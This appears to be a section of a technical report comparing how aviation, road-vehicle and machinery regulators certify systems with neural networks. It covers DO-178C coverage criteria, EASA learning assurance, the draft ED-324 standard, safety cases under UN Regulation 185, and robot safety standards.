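### How conventional software gets approved

The evidence that a program needs depends on the worst effect its failure could have:

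| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload, and a minor one does so only slightly. Level D has far fewer objectives than Level C, largely because it doesn't require anyone to check the source code.

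At Levels A to C, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. For example, software might have to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. A detailed requirement might be to sound the warning when the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or its flaps are set for landing. Reviewers trace this requirement to a line of code and back. Testers write their tests from the requirement, not the code.

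*Structural coverage* then shows which parts of the code those tests have exercised. If some code never ran, the developers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and decision coverage requires every decision to come out both ways. For modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for the landing warning:

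| Test | Gear up | Below 500 feet | Landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. The outcome changes within each pair. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows with the number of conditions, and a decision with 20 conditions may need only 21 tests instead of about a million.

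If the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", the warning would sound only when the aircraft is both low and set for landing. Two tests could achieve decision coverage without exposing the mistake, one with all three conditions true and another that is the same except that the gear is down. Tests 1 and 4 would expose it because the program would stay silent in both. But no coverage measure would reveal that the limit should have been 800 feet, since the code would match its requirement.

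DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal verification. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proven when it could be false, and developers must justify every assumption. For the landing warning, one proof could cover every height. To replace structural coverage as well, developers must show that their requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer.

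### Where a neural network does not fit

The program that runs a neural network can meet DO-178C without much trouble. It mostly multiplies and adds, so developers can write requirements for those operations, trace the code to them and test it. The network's learned weights are harder to certify because they can't be traced to written requirements in the same way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, list this missing link among the hurdles to certification in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

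Structural coverage also stops being useful. Processing a single image can run all the code, and an unwanted behaviour would be spread across weights that the program uses for every input.

DO-333 helps only partly. Verifiers have proved several properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but those properties leave much of the networks' advice unspecified, so they are not a complete set of requirements. A safety net comes closer to having a complete set, because the original table gives the right answer at every grid point.

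### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. This work has to show that the learned component meets its requirements and handles new or disturbed inputs. Engineers often draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the diagram a W.

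Suppose a company wants approval for a network that reads runway signs from a camera while an aircraft taxis. The company first defines the operational design domain (ODD), which might be signs up to 60 metres away, in daylight or at dusk, with no more than light rain. The aircraft's safety assessment determines the assurance level, and the company sets requirements for the network, such as misreading at most 2 percent of signs.

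The company then writes requirements for its data. The images must represent the whole ODD, with accurate labels and no critical gaps, and the company must record where they came from. The company divides the images into independent sets for training, tuning and final testing. Aviation documents call the tuning set "validation data", a term unrelated to validating that a system is fit for real use.

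During training, the company documents every step from the raw images to the finished model, so engineers and auditors can trace the cause of an error. It could also argue that its training software reliably produces safe models, but it would then have to qualify that software as a tool. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to focus on the finished model, which no longer changes.

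To verify that model, the company measures its performance on images kept out of training, including noisy and unusual ones. EASA also wants a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how badly the model could do on new inputs. If the network misreads 100 of 10,000 independent test signs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true error rate is about 1.2 percent, which meets the 2 percent requirement. The bound applies only to signs from the same source as the test images. Mathematicians can also derive bounds from the size and structure of a network, but for large networks these can exceed 100 percent, which makes them uninformative.

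Finally, the company converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not made the model worse. The company could run all 10,000 test images through both versions and examine every difference. If it later changes the computer, it has to work out which checks to repeat.

EASA also requires explanation and recording. Engineers and auditors need enough insight into the model to investigate its errors, while pilots need to know when they can rely on it. The system must also record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

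Even a network that passes all these steps may not be eligible for approval. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and would accept no learned components at Level A or B. It also would not lower a network's level just because the network is part of a larger system.

### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for binding requirements, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). EASA classifies systems by the role left to people. Level 1 systems help people gather information or make decisions. Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026).

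EASA's AI proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it is initially limiting how critical the systems may be and does not permit them to keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process.

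According to 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, an article on a drone industry blog, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is the only restriction, the proposal is more permissive than EASA's earlier position, because it would admit some systems whose failure could be hazardous (Level B).

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for these settings if nobody can understand or track their decisions. The objection applies directly to Level 2, where the system acts and a person oversees it. Human oversight is weak protection if the person has only seconds to notice a mistake. EASA acknowledges in its own paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for workable arrangements for alerting,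 override and recovery.

Public comments closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet released a second proposal, planned for 2026, which is meant to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management.

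EASA has also been preparing for systems outside the first proposal. A draft third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

In aviation, industry standards usually supply the detail that a requirement for representative data leaves out, such as how a manufacturer should choose the images and document the choice. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the US, has worked on a standard for machine learning. It will be called both ED-324 and ARP6983, and would give manufacturers a common process that both EASA and the FAA could accept, as they do DO-178C.

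The draft treats one or more trained models and the processing of their data as a single unit called a *machine learning constituent*. Developers set requirements for this unit, manage its data, train the models and verify the results. They then implement it under DO-178C and the equivalent hardware standard, both unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that developers have to compare the implemented model with the trained one in the context of the whole system or software, because checks on individual parts cannot show that the implemented model still performs as the trained one did.

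According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, at Level C or below. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but excludes information security and human factors.

The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepting errors. These statements agree only if the requirement specifies how many errors are acceptable. A sign reader that gets 1 percent of signs wrong is "correct" under a 2 percent requirement, so someone has to justify why 2 percent is safe.

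The standard is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. EASA had worried that the standard would not be ready in time to support its rules, and the standard was not ready for the consultation on the first proposal.

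### The FAA's case-by-case approach and NASA's advice

The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The agency plans to approve only fixed models at first, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. In late September 2026, it had no draft aircraft certification policy out for comment on any subject, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page.

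When existing rules do not settle how to show compliance, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the evidence in an *issue paper*. The FAA has told industry that it expects requirements, and evidence about the deployed model, under six headings. For the sign reader, they would cover:

- how closely its answers match the labels in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error on new images
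- the statistical confidence in its answers
- how much an answer changes when the image changes slightly
- whether the data cover every kind of valid input

The FAA's main concern about the draft joint standard is that it focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed model. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an interviewee named Ford similarly argues for verifying a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it is a neural network. This is reasonable as far as tests can reveal the behaviour. But reviewers can also read conventional code to work out what it will do in untested cases, and they cannot do this with a large network.

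In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues tried to list the evidence that the FAA and the standards committees might ask for. They consider networks that are trained on labelled data before service and stay fixed afterwards. A manufacturer would have to show that the learned component does what the aircraft function needs and does not contribute to dangerous failures of the aircraft. The evidence covers the requirements, the choice of model, its performance, implementation and integration into the aircraft, and the checks on each of these.

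Agogino and colleagues want performance results from during development, after the model is complete, and after it is converted into a form the aircraft's computer can run. They define evidence as a record from development together with a statement that someone can verify. A folder of test images therefore counts as evidence only when it accompanies such a statement, for example "the folder contains at least 300 images of every sign type at dusk".

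They deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough for each level of criticality. A manufacturer can use the list to find a missing kind of evidence, but not to decide whether it needs 300 images or 30,000.

### Learned functions under existing rules

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, took a small neural network through the FAA's issue paper process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose it because a bad recommendation would have only a minor effect, which put the network at Level D. Collins described the network's operational design domain, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that settles how to show compliance with several equipment standards. Approval of the issue paper does not by itself approve a finished product.

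This network is much easier to test than one that interprets camera images, because the old algorithm can serve as the test oracle. Suppose engineers draw 3 million flight situations from the operational profile, and the network and the algorithm agree within an acceptable margin on all of them. By the 3/r rule, the engineers can claim with 95 percent classical confidence that the network falls outside the margin in fewer than one situation in a million. They can easily add more situations, whereas testing an image network on more runway signs would require more photographs and labels.

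Christensen and colleagues report that a runway sign classifier can be compatible with existing development processes up to Level C. Their design used two dissimilar networks, which helps only if the networks rarely misread the same sign. This was a research demonstration, so it does not show that an authority would approve such a system for passenger aircraft.

EASA has worked with applicants through special conditions, which set project-specific requirements where the general rules have gaps. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager said a system for detecting other aircraft might gain certification early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

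### What the record of certified software supports

Learning assurance is modeled on DO-178C, so its value depends partly on how well that process has worked. The National Research Council saw no scientific basis for inferring a failure rate from the process. Daniels and Tudor, however, cite a record of nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because DO-178B software failed to implement its requirements.

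Suppose those airliners flew a billion hours in total. By the 3/r rule, we could then say with 95 percent classical confidence that losses of this kind occur fewer than three times per billion hours, counting all the certified software on each aircraft together. This is an excellent record, but the development process may not be the only reason for it. The aircraft also had redundant computers and trained crews, and the industry investigates incidents and corrects faults before they recur. Nobody flew a comparable fleet with software from a cheaper process, so we can't tell how much difference the process made.

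The record also excludes accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, software that followed its specification repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and 346 people died in the crashes. The good record is therefore evidence mainly for the step from written requirements to code, and in a neural network, training replaces that step.

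There is also a statistical reason why process evidence may be worth less for a network. Rushby and colleagues argue that a demanding process makes software more likely to have no dangerous faults. That is plausible for the landing warning, but not for a sign reader known to misread 1 percent of signs, if some of those errors could be dangerous. Engineers have to measure how often the sign reader makes dangerous errors, because its safety depends on that rate. Small networks are an exception when engineers can check every possible input.

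The FAA is therefore right to insist on evidence about the deployed model, but interpreting that evidence still requires process records. An error rate of 1 percent means little if the developers tuned the network on the test images, and the records of how they used their data are the best way to find out.

Restricting networks to Level C and below also makes measuring their failure rates more realistic. For a major failure condition, the FAA's guidance allows an average probability on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour. Supporting that figure at 95 percent classical confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could log those hours in one year, with the network running but its output hidden from the crew. The same fleet would need 100 years to support the figure for a hazardous condition and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one.

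## How road vehicle regulators use tests and safety cases

Aviation authorities limit the risk from learned components by keeping them out of the most critical functions. Makers of driverless cars can't do that, because the cars rely on neural networks to detect pedestrians. Road vehicle regulators increasingly ask manufacturers for a safety case and use tests to check it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* is material such as test results, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

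### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on city streets at up to 12 metres per second (27 miles per hour), day and night, in dry or wet weather. Its safety case might claim that when a pedestrian steps into the road at least 30 metres ahead, the car fails to stop in time in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The company divides this into three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
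|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian within 0.5 seconds, except in at most 1 in 2,000 encounters | No late detection in 6,000 recorded encounters |
| The car then starts full braking within 0.3 seconds, except in at most 1 in 4,000 encounters | No failure in 12,000 simulated encounters |
| The brakes then stop the car within 20 metres | 60 stops on a test track, half of them on a wet surface, the longest 18 metres |

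The argument is that the car travels 9.6 metres in the first 0.8 seconds, which leaves 20.4 metres for braking. If all three sub-claims hold, the car stops in time except in the 0.75 in 1,000 encounters that the first two sub-claims allow for, which is within the limit.

An assessor should first check the statistics. The 3/r rule gives each of the first two limits with 95 percent confidence in the classical sense. Both limits have to hold, so their sum has only 90 percent confidence. For the brakes, 60 good stops alone would be consistent with a failure rate of 5 percent, so that sub-claim depends on physics and on the spare distance. The car needs to slow by at least 3.5 metres per second every second, and it might not do so with worn tyres on wet leaves.

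A more serious doubt is whether the recordings represent real driving conditions. Suppose 5 percent of real encounters happen on rainy nights, but only 12 of the 6,000 recordings do. The system could detect the pedestrian in all 12 and still miss 22 percent of pedestrians in those conditions. That alone would cause 11 failures in 1,000 encounters, eleven times the limit. The company would have to record many more encounters on rainy nights or exclude such nights from the operational design domain (ODD).

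The assessor should also ask how the simulated pedestrians behave. If they always keep walking, the tests don't cover someone who hesitates, steps back and then runs. The three sets of tests may have used different software releases. The branch may also be incomplete, because no sub-claim states that the car keeps braking once it has started, or that a remote assistant can't tell it to drive on.

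### Looking only for support

Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment with 27 programs, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She also complained that nobody had properly evaluated whether safety cases work.

Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case, completed shortly before the fire, had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

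Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers. A more detailed remedy is *Assurance 2.0*, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies to driverless cars. Authors write down *defeaters*, which are reasons why each step of the argument might be wrong, and must refute them or openly accept the remaining risk. "The recordings contain too few rainy nights" would be a defeater for the first sub-claim. The framework also uses results from cars in service to update the requirements and test cases.

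Defeaters make it harder to ignore a known doubt, but authors who want approval can still choose doubts they know how to answer. Independent assessors reduce this problem if they can demand new tests. In the Nimrod case, an outside company reviewed the work but failed to stop it.

### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has largely the same technical content but is meant for a wider group of countries, including the US and China.

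The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain (ODD), including those that can ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, stays under other rules. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a stricter benchmark than the national average crash rate.

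The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, an organised way of finding and controlling risks from development until the cars leave service. Internal and independent external auditors check it regularly. The manufacturer must also describe the ODD, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The safety case must show that the dangers are known and controlled, and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

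Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible and explain its limits. UN guidelines that predate the regulation list five things to examine: what the simulator can model, how closely it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the relevant ODD. The manufacturer proposes how closely the simulation must match real measurements, and the authority judges whether that is close enough.

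The authority can also run *confirmatory tests*. According to draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the assessor chooses test scenarios using the system's description and the claims in the safety case. The scenarios can be inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. If the car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

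After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars, report dangerous events to the authorities and use what they learn to update their analysis. Each car also needs a protected data recorder. The European Commission has since proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo's school bus fault shows why such a plan would be useful.

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the Commission has also tested simpler danger signs on recordings of human driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a crash rated as more dangerous than normal driving about 88 percent of the time, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This measure helps find incidents to investigate, but a driverless car could keep a safe distance from other vehicles and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

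UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It will bind the members of a 1958 agreement, such as the EU and Japan, except those that object or opt out. Members recognise each other's approvals.

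The Global Technical Regulation does not bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it. If a country decides it can't, it gives its reasons in writing.

### Why there are few fixed pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but don't state how many tests would show this.

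Fixed marks are possible for narrow tasks. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, has one for cut-ins. If the other car's movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

c/12 + 0.35 seconds

where c is the closing speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second this is 1.6 seconds, or a gap of 24 metres. The simple simulated car that started braking after half a second needed 26.25 metres, so it would fail.

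Such a formula would be hard to write for every situation in a city. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rule for approving driverless systems, supplements tests with the manufacturer's documents, citing the systems' complexity. It also suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the 3/r rule, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour. A manufacturer would therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence to show that its system meets the limit.

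Disagreement among the experts has also left gaps. They considered several ways to explain how manufacturers should analyse which test situations are critical but agreed on none, so they proposed deleting the explanation (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). A proposal on testing how a car brings itself to a safe state removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain their choice and number of scenarios. Other draft guidance does encourage sample-size calculations for tests with human participants.

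Manufacturers choose how to compare their system with a competent and careful driver. They may use a model of a driver, use data from real drivers or define good behaviour directly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which no approach is presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same requirement using quite different standards of driving.

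The UN forum plans to consider adopting the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)), so the guidance may not be final when the regulation takes effect. The British government has already found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching rule for assessing them, and that some assessment rules have no matching requirement.

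Some manufacturers now use a single neural network for the entire driving task, from camera images to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Japan has proposed considering special requirements for these systems because their decisions are hard to explain and their failures hard to reproduce. A manufacturer that can't explain a failure will also struggle to find the cause of a test collision. The Netherlands has suggested regulating how companies manage data, training and changes. This would avoid special tests for AI and new approvals for each model update, but someone would still have to test each new model.

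### Approval before sale and action afterwards

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a vehicle doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect, as it did with Waymo's school bus fault.

Federal standards cover areas such as brakes and crash protection, but none specifies how well an automated system must drive. A company can therefore put a driverless car with ordinary controls on the road without showing a federal regulator a safety case. The law also requires federal standards to be objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is difficult to turn into an objective standard. Self-certification need not be an obstacle, since the US has already used parts of another global regulation in its own standards while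 keeping self-certification, as MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, points out.

The US government has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*) and is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and remote assistance. Comments are open until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

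Until the standards change, a car without the required controls needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox received one in the summer of 2026. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that by September NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin, which Tesla had put on the road without going through the exemption process. Both cases concern the vehicle's design, and an exemption is not a finding that the software drives well.

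California requires autonomous vehicle companies to get permission in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A second agency decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV can also suspend permits, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

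The DMV's revision of its permit rules, first published in April 2025, requires at least 50,000 test miles before a company can move a car to the next stage. Driving that far without a crash supports an upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles at 95 percent classical confidence, which is about 15 times the human crash rate in the IIHS study. The requirement can keep out a company that has barely tested its cars, but meeting it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

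China, like the EU, approves vehicles before sale. Its ministries began a pilot programme for more highly automated cars in November 2023. In December 2025 they approved two models that can drive themselves on specified roads, one at up to 50 kilometres per hour and the other at up to 80, with a person ready to take over. A Chinese representative told UN experts in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions.

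### Four standards and Waymo's safety case

Most manufacturers also draw on industry standards. Each deals with a different way in which the car might hit the pedestrian:

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in electronics and software | The brake computer fails |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance with nothing broken, and foreseeable misuse | The detector misses someone in a rain cape |
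| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The training data contain too few rainy nights |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | No sub-claim covers the remote assistant |

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each danger an assurance level from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. A driverless car has no driver, which raises the levels. Developers trace requirements to tests and measure code coverage, and at level D the standard highly recommends MC/DC. As with DO-178C, these methods suit conventional software, such as the braking program, but not neural networks.

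Under ISO 21448, engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't. They set a target for the remaining risk and have to justify that their tests are enough to show the vehicle meets it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for learned components. Like AMLAS, it links the vehicle's safety requirements to requirements for the model's data, training and tests. The manufacturer has to derive an acceptable miss rate for pedestrians from the hazards identified for the vehicle, because ISO/PAS 8800 does not set one.

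UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that a safety case must either address or justify omitting, which helps to expose missing sub-claims. It also requires independent assessment and measurements that show whether the claims still hold in service, but it sets no minimum test mileage. Koopman, who criticised Waymo's claim to be saving lives, led the writing of the standard.

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The safety case's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how ISO 26262 defines safety. Under that claim, Waymo groups dangers by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or its operation in service, which includes matters such as remote assistance. Waymo also checks separately whether the argument is sound and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The company said in an earlier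 paper that it adapts ISO 26262 to driverless cars instead of following it strictly.

Waymo compares its software's driving with that of a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. In a 2022 study, it simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which one driver had to respond to another's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. The model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but Waymo built it and ran the simulations itself.

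Waymo has published its method but not the full evidence for each release. Outsiders can see that the safety case should cover stopping for pedestrians, but they can't check whether the recordings include enough rainy nights. Waymo also used this process to approve the August 2025 release under which its vehicles drove past stopped school buses. One fault doesn't prove that the method is poor, but it shows that a careful internal safety case can miss an obvious danger.

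### Assessors' judgement or fixed tests

The best argument for relying on assessors is that manufacturers can prepare for a fixed test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. Developers of a driverless car can prepare without such deception, by training it on the published scenarios. An assessor who reads the safety case can look for its weakest point and test that.

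The opposing view is that a safety case is too easy to get approved. The manufacturer chooses the claims, the reference driver and most of the evidence, and knows far more about the system than the assessor does. Manufacturers also usually pay the organisations that test their vehicles for European approval. Since countries under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could look for a lenient authority. These are good reasons to doubt approvals based on judgement alone, especially while the guidance is unfinished. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, describes the rules as a beginning and operation as the true test. That is a good reason for close monitoring, but relying on operation to test the vehicles would leave other road users to bear the risk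 of a weak approval.

A short list of fixed tests would still be useful as a minimum. One obvious test is whether a car stops for a school bus when other cars are waiting beside the bus. A regulator could require manufacturers to run the list on every new release, since repeating tests in simulation takes little effort. A failure would be enough to stop a release, although passing would not show that the car is safe.

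Assessors' own tests are also much better at disproving a claim than at supporting it. Suppose an assessor stages 20 ordinary encounters with a dummy pedestrian. A car that fails once in 100 encounters, ten times the rate the company claims, would have an 82 percent chance of passing them all. Suppose the assessor instead notices the 12 recordings from rainy nights and stages all 20 encounters in those conditions. A car that misses 22 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights would miss about four of the 20. If the company's claim were true, the car would miss at most 0.4 on average, even if all its failures happened on rainy nights.

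## How machinery and medical device regulators treat learned components

Driverless cars and some new aircraft functions depend on neural networks, so their regulators have to decide how to judge these networks. Makers of factory robots have mostly avoided this problem by using neural networks only for the work itself and relying for safety on a few simple functions that an outside laboratory can certify, such as a scanner that stops the robot. If the certified functions cover every danger, a network that picks parts from a bin can make mistakes without hurting anyone.

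### Safety functions without learned parts

The general electronics standard IEC 61508 gives each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL), its version of an assurance level. For functions in continuous use, Daniels and Tudor reproduce the failure rates and the failure-free hours that would qualify existing software at 95 percent classical confidence:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
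|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The hours are for the strict end of each range, so demonstrating SIL 2 takes as long as demonstrating the warehouse robot's claimed rate of one contact in ten million hours. Few manufacturers have an operating record that long, so they usually calculate the hardware's failure rate and follow the software development methods that the standard recommends for the level.

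Those recommendations offer little support for learned components. The standard's 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. A manufacturer may still use it but has to justify the choice to the assessor.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, takes a similar approach. By default, its 2011 edition required safety functions to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours and to keep working after any single fault. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each safety function individually.

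Suppose a robot arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, and a laser scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect a person and send the signal. Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so the person covers 0.96 metres in the 0.6 seconds before the arm stops. The scanner has to trigger at that distance plus an allowance for an outstretched hand, and neither figure depends on what the arm's neural network was doing.

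ISO 3691-4 is the matching standard for mobile robots like the one in the warehouse. One of its test objects is an upright cylinder 70 mm wide and 400 mm high, roughly the size of a lower leg. The robot has to stop for anything that size, so nobody needs to define what a person looks like. But the robot also stops for table legs, and a scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can miss someone leaning into the robot's path from a platform. A neural network that processes camera images could handle both cases better, which is why manufacturers want to use learned components in safety functions.

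ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety from 2024, describes when that might be possible. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing safety standards in full.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up for the gaps.
- Class III: nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

The report also distinguishes between AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, AI that only helps to develop one, and AI that engineers have completely separated from the safety function. A large neural network that uses camera images to decide when to brake would be in Class II at best. The report contains no requirements, so a laboratory can't certify a robot against it. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

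### Humanoid robots

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. If a uniform pole 1.7 metres long topples from upright, its tip hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid robot therefore has to keep its balance until it can sit or kneel, and the software that balances it is often a neural network trained in simulation. In that case the network is part of what makes the robot safe, so the maker can't simply separate the learned component from the safety functions.

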